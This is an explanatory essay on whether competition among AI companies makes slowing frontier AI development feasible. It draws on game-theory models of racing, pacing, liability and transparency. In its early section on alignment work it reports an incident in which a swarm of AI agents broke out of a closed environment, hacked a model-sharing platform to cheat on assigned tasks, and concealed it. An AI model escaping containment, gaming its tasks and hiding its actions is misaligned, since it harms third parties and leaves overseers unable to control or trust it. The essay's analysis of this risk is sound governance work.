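# Can AI development be slowed under capitalist competition, and who can afford to try?

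## The argument and the terms it uses

People who work on AI safety and governance disagree about whether anyone can slow the development of AI while companies compete to build it. Many of them fear that a sufficiently capable AI system whose goals differ from those its makers intended could escape human control and do catastrophic harm. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) reported that the median machine-learning researcher surveyed gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity. By contrast, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), President Trump and many others foresee a safe future for AI and point to the civil or criminal liability of companies whose products turn out to be unsafe. The question of whether a slowdown is feasible arises only for people who accept that the danger is serious and that more time would help.

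A few firms make the decisions. A frontier company trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and the leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Such a company rents or builds compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that training needs. It trains a neural network to predict enormous quantities of text, code and images, trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, tests it, and sells access to it. This revenue and investors' money pay for the next model. Increasingly, the current model also helps to build its successor, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, names this loop as the main reason progress sped up sharply in the summer of 2026 (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

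Alignment work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It includes training methods that do not teach a model to cheat, tools for seeing what the network is doing internally, and tests meant to catch bad behavior before release. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* recounts an incident from the same summer that shows what can go wrong. A swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that work through long tasks on their own) broke out of a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks, and hid what they were doing. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was slight, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

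Slowing AI development supports alignment work by giving it more time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that even if AI systems come to do most of this work, it still matters how much time they have.

### The argument in numbered premises

The pessimistic argument goes like this:

1. Competition rewards speed. The company that reaches a new capability first gains customers, staff and investment.
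2. A company that slows down alone loses ground, and its rivals go on to build what it held back from building.
3. Alignment work costs money, compute and time, and earns little.
4. The people inside the companies, who could object or refuse, depend on those companies for income, wealth and careers.
5. The people most concerned about the danger lack the money and compute to do the work themselves or to outweigh those who are racing.
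6. So neither a slowdown nor adequate alignment work is feasible.

The pseudonymous essayist A. Nobody makes the most absolute version of the argument in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, writing that in a free market "the most reckless companies will outperform the most responsible ones." Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, makes a narrower claim from experience: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). Racing here means developing capabilities as fast as possible.

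Two ideas from economics do most of the work in the argument. One is the externality, a cost that an activity puts on people who have no say in it. A factory that saves on filters and fouls a river leaves the bill with the fishermen downstream. Some invented numbers show how this could work with AI. Suppose a company can release a model three months sooner by skipping tests, that the head start is worth $10 billion to it, and that skipping them adds one chance in a thousand of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is then $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company cannot lose more than everything it has. If it is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is $1 billion, and on its own books hurrying looks like a bargain. The other $99 billion is a hazard externality: the part of the danger from a company's speed that falls on others and so does not enter its own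 calculation. (Hazard, in this usage, is the rate at which a catastrophe may occur, given that none has occurred yet.)

The other idea is the collective-action problem, in which every member of a group would be better off if all of them acted, but each does better by leaving it to the others. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how this could happen. One company cuts its safety testing to release earlier, which improves its market position and worsens everyone else's. The others cut theirs to catch up. All of them end up in roughly the positions they started from, but spending less on safety than they would have liked. The collective-action problem therefore harms the companies themselves, whereas an externality harms outsiders. A company with no rivals would not face the collective-action problem but could still impose the externality.

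### The reply that payoffs can change

Premises 1 to 3 are claims about what is profitable. The reply is that laws, agreements and customs help determine what is profitable, and that people acting together can change all three. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "[n]othing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. He also calls the present race among a handful of unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. So he can accept much of what the pessimist says about today's incentives while denying that they are permanent.

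Drug makers are the standard example of companies that compete hard and hurry to market yet rarely race to the bottom on safety. Grey and Segerie attribute this to regulators who refuse approval without extensive testing, the threat of massive liability, and doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a proven record. AI companies face much weaker versions of these pressures, or none. A pessimist may see that as the whole problem, while someone who favors regulation may see which pressures need to be created.

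Another reply is that the premises are wrong about the payoffs even now. If winning the race carries a large chance of a catastrophe that would also destroy the winner, winning is worth less than it looks, and a company or country that expects its rival to hold back may prefer to hold back too. Grace and Carlsmith both argue this, and formal race models show when it holds. The reply depends on the racers believing in the danger, since one that thinks the risk is negligible still has the usual reason to race.

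Another argument challenges the premise that alignment work earns little by pointing to incentives within the market. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says customers can have a similar effect. The extent of the effect depends on whether outsiders can distinguish careful work from work that only looks careful. Grey and Segerie doubt that customers can, because customers struggle to judge the safety of an AI system and may simply buy the one with better features.

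The pessimist can reply that passing a law or striking an agreement is itself a collective act, open to the same free riding. The writer A. Nobody expects companies to dodge any rules for profit and governments to carry on in secret for military advantage. The two sides now need to say which slowdown they mean.

### Kinds of slowdown

In a unilateral slowdown, one company slows while its rivals stay free to race. A common slowdown binds all the leading companies, by agreement or by law. Premise 2 concerns only unilateral slowdowns, and it has an exception for a company with a comfortable lead. Such a company can do what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", which means slowing down and spending the time on safety without falling behind. It can do this only for as long as its lead lasts, which may not be long if everyone is racing hard. The alternative, "dropping out of the race", means slowing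 or stopping even though others will pass. A company that drops out can still publish safety research for everyone to use, but the companies that keep racing still pose the danger it wanted to avoid.

Even if a company that slows down alone loses ground, all the companies might still be able to slow down together. The step from premise 2 to the conclusion therefore needs a further claim (A), that no agreement or law will ever bind all the leading companies. Nobody asserts A outright, and most shorter versions of the argument leave it unstated.

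It also depends on how many countries "all" includes. A law in one country can bind the companies there and leave foreign ones free, so the premise about losing ground then applies to countries instead of companies. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about domestic regulation but finds the international case much harder, because no body has authority over states as a government has over companies. Grace, however, points out that if the United States would gladly slow down if it didn't fear China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both do.

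The other distinction is between a pause and pacing. A pause stops capability development for a time, while pacing means developing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. The heads of the leading American companies meant pacing when they supported a slowdown in September 2026, and Amodei said explicitly that it did not mean halting model training or technical progress. Martin connects this preference to a fatalistic belief in the industry that somebody is sure to invent the technology sooner or later, which makes an indefinite pause look impractical, though slowing down a little might still give time to get the guardrails right. An objection to a worldwide pause may therefore not apply to pacing. The hazard externality, though, discourages both, because even modest pacing requires a company to give something up mostly for other people's benefit.

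### Four meanings of "infeasible"

People who call a slowdown infeasible can mean at least four things.

They may mean that it is *impossible*, however much anyone wanted to do it. A. Nobody says roughly this about a worldwide ban, partly because anyone with enough computing power could develop the technology in a basement. But Carlsmith observes that frontier AI relies on very large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a way to restrict it. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to.

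They may mean that it is *too costly for the actor*. The company could slow down, but would lose more than it is willing or able to lose. Mills reports that industry insiders say the race may be "impossible to reconcile" with safety, but much of the article's evidence is about money. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, and stock market listings at multi-trillion-dollar valuations that depend on ever better models. Those are heavy costs, and a rule that imposed the same costs on every rival would change how much each company stood to lose by slowing.

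A slowdown may be *unstable once begun*. The companies could start one, but each would gain by quietly breaking it and knows that the others would too. Grey and Segerie point out that a company cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards unless someone outside can enforce the promise. Government commitments can also be fragile. A 2023 order by President Biden required the makers of powerful models to share safety details with the government, but President Trump rescinded it after taking office.

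Or a slowdown may be *politically unlikely*, meaning that it is possible, affordable and perhaps even stable, but the people in power will not choose it. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War, though the United States and the Soviet Union did sign those treaties. Political will can also change quickly, and Carlsmith expects it might as AI begins to transform everyday life.

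The distinction between these meanings matters because each calls for a different remedy. Liability or a subsidy can offset a cost, and inspectors can help maintain an agreement that companies would otherwise break. Neither remedy helps much where legislators do not want a slowdown. The table lists each premise with what it obstructs.

| Premise | What it obstructs | Sense of "infeasible" |
|---|---|---|
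| Competition rewards speed | A unilateral slowdown; also a common one, since breaking it pays | Too costly; unstable |
| A company that slows alone loses ground | A unilateral slowdown only | Too costly |
| Alignment work costs much and earns little | Adequate alignment work, even during a common slowdown | Too costly |
| Insiders depend on their companies | Pressure from within for any slowdown or for more alignment work | Too costly for the employee |
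| The most concerned lack money and compute | Independent alignment work; campaigns for a law | Too costly; politically unlikely |
| Unstated: nothing will bind all the leading companies | A common slowdown | Unstable, politically unlikely or impossible, depending on who argues it |

Only the unstated premise supports the word "impossible". Whether a pause is infeasible is also a separate question from whether it is unwise. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but the reasons he gives (authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, safe AI is achievable) bear mostly on whether a pause would be desirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was out of reach, so he evidently thinks a single company can stop.

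### Economic freedom and leverage

Premises 4 and 5 are about people, and they mix two separate concepts. Economic freedom to act is the ability to bear the loss of income, wealth or position that comes from acting on a safety concern. Leverage is the ability of a person or group to change the pace or conduct of AI development through their actions.

A retired dentist with a paid-off house has the economic freedom to protest outside a data center every weekday without losing anything, but that freedom alone may not slow anyone down. An engineer whom a frontier company badly needs to keep a large training run going has leverage, at least for as long as the company cannot replace her. But her right to live in the country depends on the job, and most of her wealth is equity (shares, or rights to shares) that vests, or becomes hers to keep, only if she stays for several years, so she would risk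 both by using her leverage.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, so he could evidently afford that loss. A company can replace one researcher. But Martin lists Coxon's public warning among the events that pushed the debate about self-improving AI into the mainstream, which suggests that whatever leverage he had came more from speaking in public than from withdrawing his labor.

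The same distinction applies to groups. People with little money and no compute may still have votes, and employees a company could replace one at a time are harder to replace all at once. Relatedly, Grace objects to loose talk of what "we" can do about AI because the speaker usually has one group in mind, such as AI safety researchers or the United States, and other groups may have good options even if that one has none.

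## When profit-seeking firms race and when they hold back

Whether a company would hold back if it expected its rivals to do so depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Game theory is the usual tool for working that out. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and what each player receives from every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

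### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) introduces it with two robbers held in separate cells. A prosecutor tells them that if only one confesses, that robber will go free and the other will serve a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if neither does, both get token sentences. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both are worse off than if they had stayed silent.

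If two AI companies replace the robbers, the payoffs might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the first in each cell is company A's payoff.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing earns A one point more than pacing whether B paces (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0), so trusting B to pace doesn't change A's best choice. If A is 90 percent sure that B will pace, pacing is worth 2.7 points on average and racing 3.7. If A is only 10 percent sure, pacing is worth 0.3 and racing 1.3.

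The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's description of hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that a player gains less by exploiting a cooperative partner than by cooperating. In the AI version, a company that races while its rival holds back might get 2 points, rather than the 4 it would get by also holding back, because racing risks a disaster that would ruin the winner too.

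| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does. The game has two equilibria, one where both companies pace and one where both race, and both companies prefer the first. If A gives probability p to B's pacing, then pacing is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should pace when p is above one half. Because A's choice depends on its confidence in B, people also call the stag hunt an assurance game or a trust dilemma. A needs more confidence when pacing alone would leave it worse off. If A lost 2 points by pacing alone, instead of getting zero, it would need to be more than 75 percent sure that B would pace.

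Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) generalize these tables in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A company has more reason to cooperate when it is more confident that others will, when mutual cooperation is worth more, when it loses less by cooperating alone, when it gains less by exploiting a cooperative rival, and when the outcome is worse if nobody cooperates. Liability and regulation mostly change the payoffs, while openness about a company's plans affects rivals' confidence that it will cooperate. Askell et al. point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

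It also helps if companies can move in turn. In a stag hunt A can slow down first, knowing that B will then prefer to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma B would race past, and A, foreseeing this, never slows. (If the same companies meet again and again, the threat of retaliation can make even a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt.)

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, read the exchange as a sign that the firms have stag-hunt preferences, meaning that each would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. The remarks are weak evidence, though, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like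 its rivals to pause and would have good reason to sound willing.

The same disagreement runs through the debate about countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the case for racing, which it describes as treating the pace of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because the race itself could bring war or an AI that nobody controls. The worse racing is compared with restraint, the less certain each state needs to be that the other will hold back, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough.

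However, neither table shows where its payoffs come from. Finding out which table fits requires deriving the payoffs from assumptions about profit and danger.

### A race with one choice and one winner

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability equal to the winner's s, the AI works and the winner gets 1. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

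In the model, if the winner's AI works, each losing team gets a payoff of 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

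s = μ/(en),

or at total safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team settles on s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams that rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then decides more of it and skimping on precautions gains less.

Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formula gives no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance is one in three, because weak teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. If both teams know both capabilities, it is about 42 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and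 colleagues conclude that ignorance is always the safest of the three, though with low enmity and a small μ, sharing everything can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

The model doesn't let teams adjust to what the others do, which matters a great deal for a slowdown. Each team chooses its safety level once, and then the race ends. No team can slow down only if the others do, or speed up again if it finds that they haven't.

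### A race in which firms can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh, the two economists who discussed Hassabis's answer, include those responses in a second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

The model has two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A firm at full speed therefore advances faster than the threshold. A firm is pacing when it is at the threshold and moves at speed g, which keeps it level.

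The danger depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard either stays constant or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

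Until there is a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability and A_j its rival's. The number α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. With α = 2 and β = 1, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4, and one more unit for the rival divides it by about 2.7. If both advance by one unit, both earn about 2.7 times as much, so the industry as a whole gains from progress. The firms discount future profits at a rate r.

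### Low, middling and high danger

As two firms race from the threshold, they move further above it, so the hazard may keep changing. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this changing hazard with a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual hazard. Their Theorem 1 compares this number with two cutoffs.

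| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

(An equilibrium here must hold up from every position the firms could reach, and each firm's plan may depend only on the current capabilities and the state of safety.)

The theorem's cutoffs come from comparing the profit gained by racing with the hazard. A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that paces. If only one firm speeds up, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α. If both do, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's extra progress cancels part of the gain.

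When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Either can abandon a pacing arrangement and guarantee itself at least the joint-racing payoff, whatever its rival does, so no arrangement to pace forever can last. Game theorists call such a game Deadlock, and the human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) faced the same ordering of payoffs in each single round.

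Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both would earn more if they paced together, and they can sustain this because a firm that breaks away prompts its rival to race too, and so earns no more than it would from joint racing. But if each expects the other to race no matter what, each does best by racing, and neither can escape by slowing down alone. If the two are level, slowing down alone doesn't even reduce the danger, because the rival takes the lead and sets the hazard for both.

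Above the upper cutoff, firms no longer all race, because self-interest alone produces some restraint. A firm with a lead gains by pacing on the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows, because the period of safety is worth more than the part of the lead it gives up.

However, a tie at the threshold is a favorable starting point. Once capabilities are far above safety, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth, with the danger present throughout. Past a certain distance, firms in the model race, even though they would have paced from the threshold with the same profits and hazard function.

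### The middle range in numbers

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.0, and they choose a hazard that rises in proportion to the distance above safety, at a slope that makes the effective hazard 0.9. Payoffs are in units of a firm's starting profit rate. From a tie on the threshold,

- joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400, and
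- joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345.

By racing, both firms throw away about 14 percent of what they could have had.

Now suppose one firm is exactly at the threshold, with a small lead of 0.1 units of capability over a rival that will never slow down. If the leader tries pacing at speed 1/2, the rival, at speed 1, catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then the leader's profit stays constant, because its own progress raises it exactly as fast as the rival's lowers it. After that the leader gives up pacing and races too. The leader therefore races from the start, because doing so is worth 0.3448 in total, while trying to pace first is worth 0.3396.

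The difference is only about 1.5 percent. If the rival does start pacing when it draws level, the paper's formulas put the value of the same attempt at about 0.370, compared with 0.3396 if it doesn't. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that the rival will join in. So racing can be an equilibrium even where a modest amount of trust would be enough to end it. These parameters are only illustrative, and others would give a different percentage, but the example shows that a company that slows alone can lose ground without losing much.

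The leader loses little by trying to slow down, partly because it can change its mind. The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, has harsher results. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both equilibria. Two rational firms become very unlikely to race forever only when trust is high. The comparison suggests that companies may find a reversible slowdown easier to begin than a permanent halt.

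### Why hidden models make pacing harder

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Real companies use models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may not know how capable those models are. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a new model becomes public only after a delay L, and that it starts to earn profits and create risk at the same moment.

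A firm that secretly races while its rival paces then has L units of time before anyone notices. By then it has built up a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival responds by racing, but it can't close the gap, and the cheat enjoys higher profits until a disaster strikes. The longer the delay, the better cheating pays. Proposition 4 says what follows:

- If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, no delay is short enough for pacing to last.
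- In the middle range, provided the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α at any distance above safety, pacing can last if the delay is no longer than a critical value L*, at which cheating and pacing are worth the same.
- From the upper cutoff upward, pacing can last whatever the delay.

Joint racing also remains a possible outcome whenever there is any delay at all.

Suppose the parameters stay the same but the hazard is a flat 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. If neither firm could ever see what the other was doing, racing against a rival that paces would be worth 0.417, both pacing 0.400, both racing 0.345, and pacing against a racer 0.256. These payoffs are in the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, so the middle range is a stag hunt only because the firms can see and respond to each other. With these numbers, L* is about 0.61, roughly the time a racing firm would take to multiply its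 profits by 3.4 if its rival stood still.

A firm that would like to pace can therefore gain by letting outsiders examine its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator who works inside the company, and name METR, which tests frontier models, as the kind of organization that could do this. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing, but their result concerns a different kind of information. In their 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and can only use this to decide how much to gamble, whereas in the 2026 model a firm learns whether its rival is keeping to the pace and can respond.

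More transparency isn't always better. *Racing to Ruin* finds that when trust is at an intermediate level, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

### What faster safety work changes

Proposition 1 shows that a higher g, meaning faster progress in alignment research and other preparations, favors pacing. Faster progress makes racing less dangerous, since the firms don't get so far ahead of safety. But it also makes pacing less of a sacrifice, since a firm can move faster while keeping level with safety, and this second effect is at least as strong. A more severe hazard also favors pacing. So does patience, if the danger grows as the firms pull away from safety, because patient firms care more about risks later in the race.

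Faster safety work doesn't always eliminate the racing equilibrium. Suppose again that the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety. As g approaches 1, racing firms get only slightly ahead of safety, so they face very little danger, and the reward for racing shrinks about as fast as the danger. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, racing remains an equilibrium for every g below 1 if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance. In the worked example, the slope is steeper, about 6.4, and racing stops being an equilibrium once g passes roughly two-thirds. If the hazard is constant instead, racing always stops being an equilibrium once g is high enough, because both cutoffs fall toward zero.

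This is only partly encouraging for funders who hope alignment research will make a slowdown easier. Faster research can move firms from a situation where they all want to race to one where they could hold back, but they may then still need a reason to trust each other.

### The objection that companies already bear the risk

Some people deny that there is a dilemma. They argue that a catastrophe would ruin or kill the people who run AI companies along with everyone else, and that those who develop AI also receive a large share of its benefits, so what is rational for a company shouldn't be far from what is rational for society. They accept that competition speeds up development, but doubt that the resulting pace is much faster than the best one. As a test, they propose checking whether companies are lobbying for rules that slow everyone down, as companies racing against their will should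 be.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is the low-hazard range. If the hazard is a flat 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same, joint racing is worth 0.435 to each firm and joint pacing is still worth 0.400, so neither would want an agreement to pace, even one it could enforce perfectly. Firms in that position aren't trapped by their rivals. The objection is therefore coherent, but whether it is right about the companies' own interests depends on the size of the hazard, which the model takes as given.

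But the model only shows the firms' interests aligning with each other's. A disaster in the model does nothing except end the firms' profits, so the model leaves out the harm to the rest of the world. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took any of that harm into account.

With a hazard of 0.3, the two firms together gain about 0.07 by racing instead of pacing. The expected harm would exceed that gain if a disaster also cost outsiders more than about 0.77, discounted at the firms' own rate. That threshold is less than one firm would earn in one unit of time at its starting profit rate, and a catastrophe that wiped out a whole industry would presumably cost the rest of the world far more.

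The model also leaves out the benefits outsiders may get from faster progress, such as better medicine. A defender of racing can argue that those benefits outweigh the harm, but that argument rests on what speed does for society rather than on the companies bearing the risk themselves. Askell and colleagues write that a company does consider failures that would hurt it or its customers, but could still give them too little weight.

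The lobbying test is reasonable, since firms in the middle range would welcome a rule that bound both firms, while those in the low range would oppose it. The heads of the leading American companies expressed support for pacing in September 2026, which counts against the objection by this test. The evidence isn't conclusive, because expressing support is easy. Critics have also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the market, and a company might support it for that reason.

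### Where the model could mislead

The model has only two firms. With more firms, a pacing arrangement has more members that might break it, and in the calibrated model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each firm races harder as the number of firms grows. But the argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms will eventually stop extends to any number of firms, as long as each one sees immediately when another stops.

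In the worked example, both firms also know the hazard and agree on it. Real companies are uncertain and disagree, and disagreement alone can prevent a slowdown. Suppose one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.4 and the other at 0.9. The first firm's estimate is below the lower cutoff, so it wants to race. The second would prefer that both pace, but it knows its rival won't, so it races too. Persuading the first firm that the hazard is higher could then do more good than building trust between the two.

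Development costs nothing in the model, whereas training frontier AI systems is extremely expensive, so the model probably makes racing look more attractive than it is. Safety progress also happens at a fixed rate in the model. Firms can't speed it up by spending money on it or slow it down by moving researchers to other work, so the model can't show whether competition leaves alignment work underfunded.

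Finally, Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that profits rise smoothly with capability, so a firm that is slightly behind still earns almost as much as the leader. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that nearly everything goes to the winner, and it reaches the opposite conclusion about the effect of danger. If a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, whoever caused it, then a firm would suffer the same harm whether it moved first or was beaten, so the harm gives it no reason to let a rival go first. A worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone, and it even widens the range of conditions in which firms rush ahead at an expected loss. The two models differ on whether a firm's own restraint can make a disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's it can, because a leader that stops advancing keeps the risk down, at least until its rival overtakes it.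 A firm that is sure somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway doesn't have this reason to wait.

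## How much speed rivalry adds

Fudenberg and Koh work out when profit-seeking firms race, but they don't calculate how much sooner powerful AI arrives as a result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, does this with a simulation. In it, three frontier companies that race get through one stretch of AI development in 18 months. They would take 69 months if one rule held all three to the pace that best serves their joint interests. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so these figures describe a scenario and are not a forecast.

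### Eighteen months of takeoff

The takeoff period, as forecasters call it, begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan measures capability between those two points on an index from 0 to 1.

Each company divides its compute among serving customers, capability research (building stronger models) and safety research. Racing companies put 45 percent into customers, 50 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Compute doubles every six months. Because better models help with research, the same amount of compute also produces progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. A racing company therefore needs about 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to finish.

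If a company cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 25 percent, takeoff lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is this small because quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, and because a slower company has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

The danger is an irreversible loss of control over AI, and it has two sources. State hazard comes from having a capable model in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. If these were the only considerations, companies would do best to hurry, since going slowly would add months of state hazard without reducing step hazard.

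The reason to slow down is to give safety research time to build up methods for aligning and testing models, which lower both hazards for every later model. In the simulation, a year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. An extra month therefore adds a month of exposure but reduces the hazard from then on.

For racing companies, the hazard totals about 1.39 over the whole period, which corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe (1 − e^−1.39). Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months.

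### What a month of delay must be worth

A catastrophe at any of the three companies wipes out the future profits of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value, and the three share the other half equally. A company a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

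Gan then asks how much hazard a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it, and calls this amount the hurdle. Suppose one company considers arriving a month later. It loses 0.25 percent of its expected payoff to discounting, because later profits are worth less. Its odds of winning the prize also get worse, which costs it another 2.5 percent. In return it makes a catastrophe less likely, but only by slowing its own models, which account for a third of the industry's hazard. So the company agrees only if a month's delay by all three would remove at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. (One percent here means 0.01 off the total of 1.39.)

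For N companies, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the strength of the contest (0.075, so that each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08) and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

| Part of the hurdle | Percent | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | Later profits are worth less |
| Hazard externality | 0.50 | The company ignores what its speed does to its rivals' profits |
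| Contest | 7.5 | A head start takes the prize away from rivals |

A common rule, which sets one research share for every company, has to clear only the 0.25 percent hurdle for discounting, while the racing hurdle is 33 times as high. Under the rule, all three companies arrive later together, so their odds of winning the prize don't change, and the whole industry's hazard falls.

The hazard externality here includes only harm to the other two companies, so it is narrower than in most discussions of AI risk. The model leaves out effects on everyone outside the industry, including the benefits customers get from better AI. The common rule therefore maximizes the companies' joint profits, and the best pace for society could be different. A company with no rivals would choose the same pace as the common rule, so in the model, rivalry accounts for the whole gap between 18 and 69 months.

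### Racing against a common rule

| | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but must put 25% of compute into safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

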